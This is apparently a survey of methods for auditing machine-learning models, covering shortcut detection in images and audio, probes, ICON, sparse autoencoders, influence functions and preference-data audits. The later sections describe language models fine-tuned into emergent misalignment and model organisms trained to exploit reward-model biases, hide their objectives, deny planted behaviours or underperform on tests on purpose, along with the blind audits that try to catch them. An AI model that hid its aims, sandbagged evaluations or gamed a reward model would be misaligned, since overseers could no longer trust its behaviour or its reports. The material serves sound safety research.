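T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and balanced models, and r is the ordinary correlation between two of their rankings. Suppose r_TA is 0.6. If r_TB is 0.8 and r_AB is 0.75, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the balanced model accounts for all the resemblance between the test and attribute models' rankings. If r_TB and r_AB are both zero, the partial correlation stays at 0.6.

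The researchers trained test models on strongly skewed data, in which each of the two rare groups had only 25 of the 10,000 images. The partial correlation was 0.85–0.97 for hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, and 0.76–0.92 for fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays. In a smaller set of brain scans, it was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

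OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the correlation. In the celebrity photographs, these were mainly in the lower part of the face. Reducing the influence of such regions in one trained network, while strengthening regions relevant to hair colour, raised its worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. The same correction helped much less with the X-rays. It raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% and slightly lowered another's. The cues for sex may be spread across the whole X-ray, and fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place, so there may be no fixed region to suppress.

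OSCAR requires roughly aligned images, and records of the attribute for enough people to train a balanced model. With those records, an auditor could also reveal unequal performance without OSCAR, by measuring accuracy separately for each group. OSCAR adds evidence about where the model finds the cue. Its significance test shuffles regions as though they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, so its p-values probably overstate the evidence.

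A single map for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore calculated the correlations for each image separately and grouped the maps into eight recurring patterns. In chest X-rays, the shortcut regions were often around the shadow of the breast or below the lungs, while the regions relevant to the diagnosis were in the lungs. In one group of celebrity photographs, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, most of which showed blond men. The researchers also used the patterns to pick out the riskiest fifth of new images, which contained well over a fifth of the errors.

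They also covered parts of the images to test whether the networks used them. Covering the regions relevant to the task usually reduced accuracy more than covering random ones. Covering the shortcut regions had smaller effects, widening the gap between groups in some datasets and narrowing it in others. These results support the task maps more strongly than the shortcut maps, although covering part of an image also makes it unlike the training images.

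### Recurring concepts in audio

OSCAR and its successor still need someone to name the attribute. A method for sound recordings instead produces its own list of candidates. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, proceed as follows:

1. They divide a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of segments and record how the classifier's output changes.
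2. They fit a simpler model to these results, which gives each segment an importance score.
3. They keep roughly the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
4. Six audio-language models describe what remains.
5. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts. The researchers keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

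Strictly speaking, this is a black-box method.

To test it, they trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with a second sound. They counted the second sound as a learned shortcut if the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without it.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Did the method name it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
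| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Yes |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Yes |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Yes, as "speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Only as "continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No, and the classifier had not learned it |

Recall here averages the share of target recordings that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejected.

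Every applause recording in the skewed data contained laughter, so a description of randomly chosen segments would probably mention laughter too. The clock was also present in the recordings but did not appear among the concepts, which is somewhat reassuring, though it may have been too quiet to appear in the audio models' descriptions. Comparing descriptions of the important segments with descriptions of random ones would show whether laughter is mentioned more often in the important ones.

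The method also listed "crowd noise" for the applause classifier whose training recordings contained no laughter. The researchers had not planted this correlation, but 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels. The method can therefore suggest a correlation that nobody was looking for, but showing that the classifier depends on it takes a separate test.

### Probes and concept vectors

Attribution maps show which parts of an input influenced a network's output, but not which features in those parts the network used. If a map highlights the lower half of a face, an auditor can't tell from the map whether the network used a beard or make-up. With probes and concept vectors, the auditor starts with a named concept and looks for it in the network's activations.

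If h is the list of activations that an input produces in one layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

P(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The auditor fits the weights w and the constant b on examples where the concept's value is known, while the network stays fixed. High accuracy on new examples shows that the layer encodes the concept in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

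A concept vector v is a direction in the same space. It can be the probe's weights w, or the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. To estimate whether the concept affects an output f, an auditor can calculate how quickly f changes as the activations move along v:

S(h) = ∇f(h) · v

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) reports the share of a class's examples for which S is positive. A share near one half means the concept has no consistent effect.

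Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. When the researchers included the tag and the stripes as concepts in the test, TCAV detected both with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but it failed to detect the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the results looked similar for models with and without a shortcut. Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty dog classifier, with a median rating of 2, and only when they had been warned about shortcuts.

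### Why a readable concept may be unused

The main objection to probes is that a network can encode a concept without using it. In the OSCAR study, Achara and colleagues trained probes to read gender from the last hidden layer of two hair-colour classifiers. The probe's AUC was 0.982 for the classifier trained on the most skewed data and 0.972 for the one trained on balanced data, even though the two classifiers differed greatly in how they treated men and women.

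The auditor's own data can also make an unused concept look important. Suppose a network on the dairy farm has two activations, h₁ = 1 for a sick cow and h₂ = 1 for the timber barn, and its output is 2h₁. It encodes the barn and makes no use of it. The auditor's photographs again show 90% sick cows in the timber barn and 10% in the brick barn. The average difference in activations between the barns is then

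v = (0.9 − 0.1, 1 − 0) = (0.8, 1)

The output changes along this vector at a rate of 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 1 = 1.6, which is positive for every photograph. TCAV would therefore give the barn the highest possible score. If both barns had the same share of sick cows, the vector would be (0, 1) and the rate would be zero. Both results come from the same network, audited with different photographs.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

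Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, address this problem by considering all the named concepts together, along with the outcome that the network predicts. ICON stands for independent canonical concepts. The method asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once stronger concepts have received their share:

1. The auditor collects the activations of one layer in a table H, with a row for each example and a column for each unit. A second table C contains the concepts and the outcome. The auditor scales every column to the same spread.
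2. A procedure called partial least squares finds weights u for the units and v for the concepts that maximise the covariance of Hu and Cv, with u and v both of length 1. This gives the combination of activations that varies most closely with some combination of concepts.
3. The procedure subtracts what this pair explains from both tables and looks for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
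4. For each pair, the method orders the concepts by the size of their weights in v. It credits the first with all the variance in Hu that it can explain, and each later one only with what it adds.
5. The method sums each concept's credit over all the pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance.

The shares satisfy

Σₖ Imp(cₖ) + σ² = 1

where Imp(cₖ) is the importance of concept k, with the outcome counted as one of the concepts, and σ² is the unexplained share. A large σ² means that the list of concepts is missing something, or that the network encodes some of them in a way that a linear method can't capture.

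In the farm photographs, sickness and the barn have a correlation of 0.8 if the barns are equally common. The network's output depends only on sickness, so sickness explains all of its variance. Taken alone, the barn would appear to explain 0.8² = 64% of it. ICON correctly puts sickness first and attributes none of the variance to the barn.

The same rule can hide a weaker shortcut. Suppose another network's output is 0.6 times sickness plus 0.4 times the barn, with both scaled to the same spread. The rule still counts sickness first and credits it with all the variance the two share, so sickness gets about 94% and the barn gets 6%, even though the barn has two thirds as much weight. ICON's designers chose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it means that a small share does not rule out a shortcut that correlates closely with the correct answer.

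### Tests with a known answer

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simple artificial images, generated by a program that let them control which concepts affected the picture. They offered each method 30 concepts from a pool of 100, of which only 15 had any effect on the images. They determined each concept's true importance by varying it and measuring how much of the layer's variance this explained. The error in a method's importance estimates ranges from 0, for a perfect match with the true values, to 1, for complete disagreement.

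| Layer | ICON's error | Best rival's error | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 | Marginal R² |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 | Partial R² |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 | Partial R² |

Marginal R² is the variance a concept explains by itself, and partial R² is the explained variance lost when an auditor removes the concept from a regression that includes all the others. Much of the competing methods' error came from concepts with no effect on the images. When the correlation between one of these concepts and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, its importance under probes grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while its importance under ICON grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

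The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the true answer is a share of variance, which ICON estimates and probe scores don't. Later layers can also discard what a hidden layer encodes, so a share of that layer's variance doesn't measure influence on the output. At the output, the much simpler partial R² did as well as ICON.

### A planted artifact in skin images

The next test used photographs of skin lesions. Such photographs contain rulers, plasters and pen marks that networks can use as shortcuts. Rane and colleagues made ten versions of the training data, adding the dark outline of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each. They audited all ten networks on the same test images. At the output, the importance ICON assigned to the artifact rose from about 0 to 43% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses, excluding the unexplained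 share. In the nine networks trained with the artifact, the accuracy due to it also rose, from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

To check for false alarms, they audited the network trained on images without the artifact, using nine sets of test images in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers for all nine sets. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation, reaching 12%, although the network stayed the same.

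A second false-alarm test used a timestamp that appeared in no training images but often accompanied the microscope outline in the test images. ICON again stayed below 1%. One kind of concept vector gave the timestamp about 9%, and another gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test set.

Comparing layers helped separate what a network encoded from what affected its output. The artifact was visible in the test images, so the early layers encoded it in both the clean network and one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanoma images. The clean network filtered it out in later layers, while the other carried it through to the output.

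These tests assume that the clean network does not respond to the artifact. This is plausible but not certain, because a dark border could resemble something the network had learned to use. Researchers could check this directly by adding the outline to individual images and recording any change in the clean network's outputs.

### Brain scans and binge drinking

In medical research, unlike in tests with planted artifacts, the shortcut a network uses is usually unknown. Rane and colleagues trained a network to distinguish frequent binge drinkers from people who never binge, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older people. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This could suggest that heavy drinking has a slight effect on the brain.

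ICON attributed more of the network's output to sex than to any of the other 29 concepts. Once sex was accounted for, binge drinking explained almost nothing further. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to drinking and several health measures, so it did not establish whether the network had learned a real sign of drinking.

The researchers then trained the network again on a sample of about the same size in which sex was unrelated to drinking, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. The remaining 3.3 points above chance could come from a weak sign of drinking or from another shortcut. The correlation between sex and drinking in the original sample, about 0.23, also fits the shortcut explanation. If the two sexes were equally represented, and the two drinking groups were too, a network that only identified sex could reach 50 + 23/2 = 61.5% accuracy, slightly more than this network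 reached the first time.

ICON found no comparable problem in a second network, which estimated people's ages from brain scans with an average error of 2.9 years. Age explained about 77% of its output, a few other concepts together explained less than 1%, and 22% remained unexplained. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex. Among people of the same age, however, a separate statistical test found no clear relationship between either of these and the network's estimates. Retired people tend to be older, so a probe will also detect information about employment in a network that estimates age well.

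Rane and colleagues recommend running a further test to confirm any concept that ICON identifies, as they did when they retrained the drinking network. The method needs only a few hundred examples with recorded concepts, but it is linear and can assess only the concepts on the auditor's list. The 22% left over in the age network could include an unlisted shortcut, which ICON could not identify.

### Discovering and removing features

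Sparse autoencoders can suggest features without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a large number of features:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

The list f says how active each feature is, and each column of D is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. W, D, b and c are learned. Training minimises

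‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active for any input. People then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. To remove feature i, an auditor subtracts its contribution and leaves everything else in place:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's column in D. Removal therefore tests use as well as encoding.

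In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this approach to correct a classifier trained on a small language model's activations to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit every label from gender alone. The researchers estimated which features most affected its answers. A person then read examples of what activated those features and marked the ones unrelated to the job, such as features that responded to gendered pronouns. Removing the marked features improved accuracy on biographies in which gender no longer matched occupation.

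The method, called SHIFT, depends on the person's judgement of which features are relevant but, unlike last-layer retraining, does not need balanced training data. The features must also be clear enough to judge. A feature that responds to both nursing and women would be hard to judge, and removing it could damage the classifier.

The autoencoder can also miss information. The difference between x and x̂ is an error term that belongs to no feature but still passes through the network. *Sparse Feature Circuits* treats these errors as separate parts of the computation. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses the same method to diagram an occupation classifier, and the diagrams include error terms that affect the output. An auditor who removes every feature related to gender may therefore leave some gender information in the network.

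Later comparisons have been less favourable to sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. They found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

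Both comparisons used concepts the researchers already had labels for, so they are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect known concepts. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to find features that nobody has labelled, where an ordinary probe would have no labels to train on. Blind audits, in which auditors search a model for a behaviour that someone else has planted, test this second use more directly.

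## Comparing models before and after training, and tracing behaviour to data

An auditor with copies of a model from before and after a round of training can run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. The subtraction removes what the two copies share, so the auditor can look for the effects of the training without a list of suspected features. If the auditor also has the training data, they can try to work out which examples caused those effects.

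### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed a simple version of this comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The auditor needs both models but not the fine-tuning data:

1. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five tokens, the auditor subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over all the samples.
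3. To decode this average difference, the auditor inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever word an activation represents, and records the most likely next tokens.
4. To amplify it, the auditor adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday requests.

Averaging over many texts shrinks the differences that depend on the particular text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts one activation by 0.1 on every text, plus a random amount of about 1 that varies from text to text. The constant shift is too small to detect in a single text, but over 10,000 texts the random part averages out to about 0.01, which makes the shift easy to see.

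Minder and colleagues' method revealed a trait that was invisible in the training data. One of the models they examined had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, by training on lists of numbers. The decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they amplified the difference, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cat café.

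To measure how informative the differences are, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each model had been trained for. They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

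| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agent did well on the secret-word models, which openly described their game. For most of the other models, the activation differences alone revealed more than 50 prompts did.

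The method also worked when the researchers compared five false-fact models with versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything chat training had changed. The agent's grades did not differ significantly.

### Why narrow training leaves a clear trace

Each of these fine-tuning datasets centres on one subject. Minder and colleagues suspect that a model can lower its loss on such data by representing the subject all the time, even when the text is unrelated to it. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and set it to its value in the original model. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that constantly representing the subject was a form of overfitting. In the Gemma model it rose slightly, but replacing the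 activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

If the explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers tested this by adding unrelated web text to the same 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably, and after adding 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the smallest Llama model, adding 4,000 samples removed the trace, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. The 91% success rate therefore applies to models trained on one narrow subject and probably overstates how often an auditor would succeed with a commercial model.

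### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

The average difference gives the auditor only one direction for each token position, but a sparse autoencoder can split the change into separate features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study why training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning. They then amplified each of the top 1,000 features in the original model and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

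The most effective was the "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-play prompts written to get around safety training. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

These results support the idea that narrow fine-tuning shifts the model's persona, but a single shift doesn't fully explain them. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while amplifying a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad data also activated different combinations of these features.

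Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad examples, when models still scored zero on the behavioural test. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test.

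This looks promising as an early warning, but the researchers selected the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor could have found them in that list by reading what activates each feature, but testing whether they cause misbehaviour would require prompts that elicit it.

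Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They picked about 30 suspicious features per model, and roughly a fifth caused misalignment when amplified. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect.

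The size of the change in a feature's activation did not predict how strongly the feature affected behaviour. An auditor who examines only the features that changed most could therefore miss the ones that matter, so auditors have to test features' effects by intervening on them.

Developers also compare versions of their commercial models in this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the document released with the model, describes an inspection of the features that changed most between stages of training. Features related to factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, as intended, and Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a sharp increase in features that represent being tested. The Opus 4.6 inspection was manual and covered selected features, so it could have missed changes that were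 small or hard to interpret.

### Forecasting the effect of a dataset

If a dataset will strengthen a feature that the model already has, it may be possible to predict this before training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed such a forecast in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To get a vector for a trait such as sycophancy, they instructed a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations. They scored a dataset by

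average of (a(training response) − a(model's own response)) · v

where v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and a is the model's average activation over a response to the same prompt. If the training responses average 3 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own responses average 1, the score is 2. Subtracting the model's own responses matters because sycophantic examples teach little to a model that would have answered that way already. The scores correlated with how strongly the models showed the trait after fine-tuning, but the method can only forecast traits that someone has thought to define.

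*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise extracts its persona directions before any model is trained to be misaligned. Directions found only after that training might describe the resulting misalignment without having helped to cause it.

### Tracing persona features to web text

Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of text the persona features come from. They used a million web documents from an open collection as a substitute for the four models' pretraining data, which are not public. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated the feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

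Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents made 21 of the 23 features more active, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned, even when the researchers turned documents into questions and answers that kept the human wording. The highest misalignment rate with human wording was 4.6%, in a version of Gemma 3 that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, and 9.6% of answers were incoherent. New questions and answers based on random documents led to a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

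Both the subject of the documents and the form of the examples therefore made a difference. The experiment leaves open whether the form mattered because of the question-and-answer structure or because of something about text written by a language model. Vetter and colleagues also stress that a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. To test whether it did, researchers would have to remove such documents and repeat the pretraining, which was beyond the team's budget.

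### Influence functions

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were added or removed, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, without training the model again. Let f be the output of interest, such as the log probability of a particular answer, and let ℓ(z) be the loss on training example z. The influence of z on f is

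I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is how the loss on the example changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇ℓ(z) by −H⁻¹ gives the direction and rate at which the weights would move if the example counted slightly more, and ∇f converts this into a change in the output. Removing one of n examples reduces its contribution to the average loss by a factor of 1/n, so the predicted change in the output is −I(z)/n.

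The three patients who cost 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 dollars make a small example. The model has a single weight c, its prediction, and squared error gives c = 3,000. For the most expensive patient, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (3,000 − 6,000) = −6,000. The Hessian is 2, and f is c itself, so

I = −1 × ½ × (−6,000) = 3,000

The formula predicts that removing this patient would lower c by 3,000/3 = 1,000 dollars, to 2,000. In fact, c would fall to 1,500, the average for the other two patients. The predicted drop is too small because the formula describes the effect of a tiny change to the data, and removing a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 copies of each patient, removing one copy of the expensive patient lowers c by almost exactly the predicted 1 dollar.

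Errors can grow when an auditor removes several examples together, because the formula adds their individual influences. If the auditor removes the two patients with the lowest costs from the original group of three, the formula predicts that c will rise to 4,000, but it actually rises to 6,000.

The formula is also harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the weights would settle nearby after a small change to the data, but developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. The Hessian also has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) identifies it as the main practical obstacle for language models.

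One common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with the product of two smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. A simpler approach leaves out the Hessian and looks for training examples whose gradients resemble that of the output. This ignores how sharply the loss on the other examples rises when each weight changes.

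### Testing the flagged examples by retraining

Influence scores rely on many approximations, so high scores need checking against models trained on different data. To do this for pretraining, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models similar to GPT-2 in *Under the Influence*, using controlled splits of the data and between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested K-FAC and two other methods on grammar and factual knowledge. The flagged examples were relevant to the output on average, but they did not always contain the property in question, and the proportion of relevant examples differed between grammar and facts. If a highly ranked document doesn't state a fact, an auditor therefore can't conclude from this alone that the ranking is wrong.

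Other researchers change the training data and measure whether the model improves. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* cites an estimate that 20–40% of the preference data used to train language models is noisy, and reports better reward models after using influence functions to help filter out examples. *IF-GUIDE* identifies examples that contribute to toxic output and penalises them during training instead of deleting them.

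Filters of this kind depend on the output the auditor chooses as f. If f is accuracy on other choices by the same annotators, an accidental error will tend to count as harmful because it conflicts with the rest of the data, but a bias most annotators share will count as helpful. To find such a bias, someone has to examine what the labels reward.

### What the annotators rewarded

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which treats a preference dataset as something to audit before any model trains on it:

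1. They convert both responses to a prompt into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model describes each feature in words after reading five pairs that strongly activate it. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
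4. They estimate how each feature relates to the annotators' choices.

The last step fits the model

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·d)

where z is the feature's value for the pair and d is the difference in length. Including d keeps a general preference for long answers from distorting the estimate of β.

They removed questions with objectively correct answers, then applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows how much some features changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

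| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
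| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, often preferred an unsafe answer to a justified refusal, whereas the annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. Developers often combine such datasets, and a model trained on both would receive contradictory signals about when to refuse.

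The sustainability result illustrates how a shortcut can arise in preference data. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of it, even where it matters. Similarly, the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF could teach a model to sound confident when it should admit that it doesn't know.

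The features capture only part of what drives people's choices. Predictions based on them had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that read the full text. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, versus 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

An overall effect can also hide disagreement. Annotators in Community Alignment generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

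*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also turns preference data into readable principles, but does so by prompting language models. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods and found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own, including the dislike of refusals in LMArena, which the older method missed.

To test whether changing the labels would change a model, they took the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and retrained a reward model with 3 billion weights. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, with no clear loss on the other tests. This is strong evidence that the original labels had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. They didn't use the retrained reward model to train a language model, so the experiment doesn't show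 how much safer that language model would be.

Swapping the labels also changed LMArena's rankings, which people use to compare chatbots. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's scale. The same biased choices can therefore distort both a model's training and its evaluation.

### A wrong label in the training of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card describes a case in which a wrong label visibly affected a model's reasoning. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem about the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed it as 48, so answering 48 earned a higher reward. In the transcript, the model repeatedly calculates 24, writes 48, corrects itself and writes 48 again, before giving 48 as its final answer.

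Researchers at Anthropic traced the answer back through the model's activations. They found a feature that promotes the output "48" and was active while the model was still processing the problem, before it had calculated anything. A second tool, which translates activations into words, described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both findings support Anthropic's explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

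The card reports that this wavering often occurred on problems with incorrect labels, but gives no count. It doesn't describe retraining the model with the label corrected, which would test the explanation directly. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary trial use. The error was visible in this case because the model could work out the right answer. On a problem it couldn't solve, it might have learned the wrong answer without any sign of conflict in its reasoning.

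## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be harmless or the auditor may have missed something. To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers run blind audits, in which one party trains a behaviour into a language model and another party tries to identify it without being told what it is. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, a term from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for other species.

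### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known blind audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which stands in for people's choices in RLHF, and to hide this aim. For example, if a reward model gave higher scores to answers that end with a proverb, a language model with this objective would add proverbs whether or not users wanted them.

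Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The teams used several techniques, including inspecting which sparse-autoencoder features were active (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). White-box access therefore played a part, but with only four teams and one model, we can't tell how much each technique contributed.

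Other researchers later built an open copy of this model from Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the copy to test a tool that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single LoRA adapter that made every version report its own behaviour. Across 100 general questions, the copy of the 2025 model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. None of its answers mentioned trying to score highly with a reward model, so a developer who relied on them could train away the 16 behaviours and still leave the underlying objective in place.

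Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because qualified auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer. The results also vary with the planted behaviour. In a second game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter did somewhat better. With it, 33.0% of responses from the two underperforming models described underperformance, against 15.8% for comparable models that did not underperform, but the descriptions didn't match the models' behaviour.

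Researchers can repeat an auditing game as often as they like with automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of test conversations with a model in parallel, and reports that the agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* extends the automated version to 56 models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations on AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They installed each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it, such as reports of tests in which it appeared. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour.

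The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with every tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
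|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, in batches | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the auditor chooses, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

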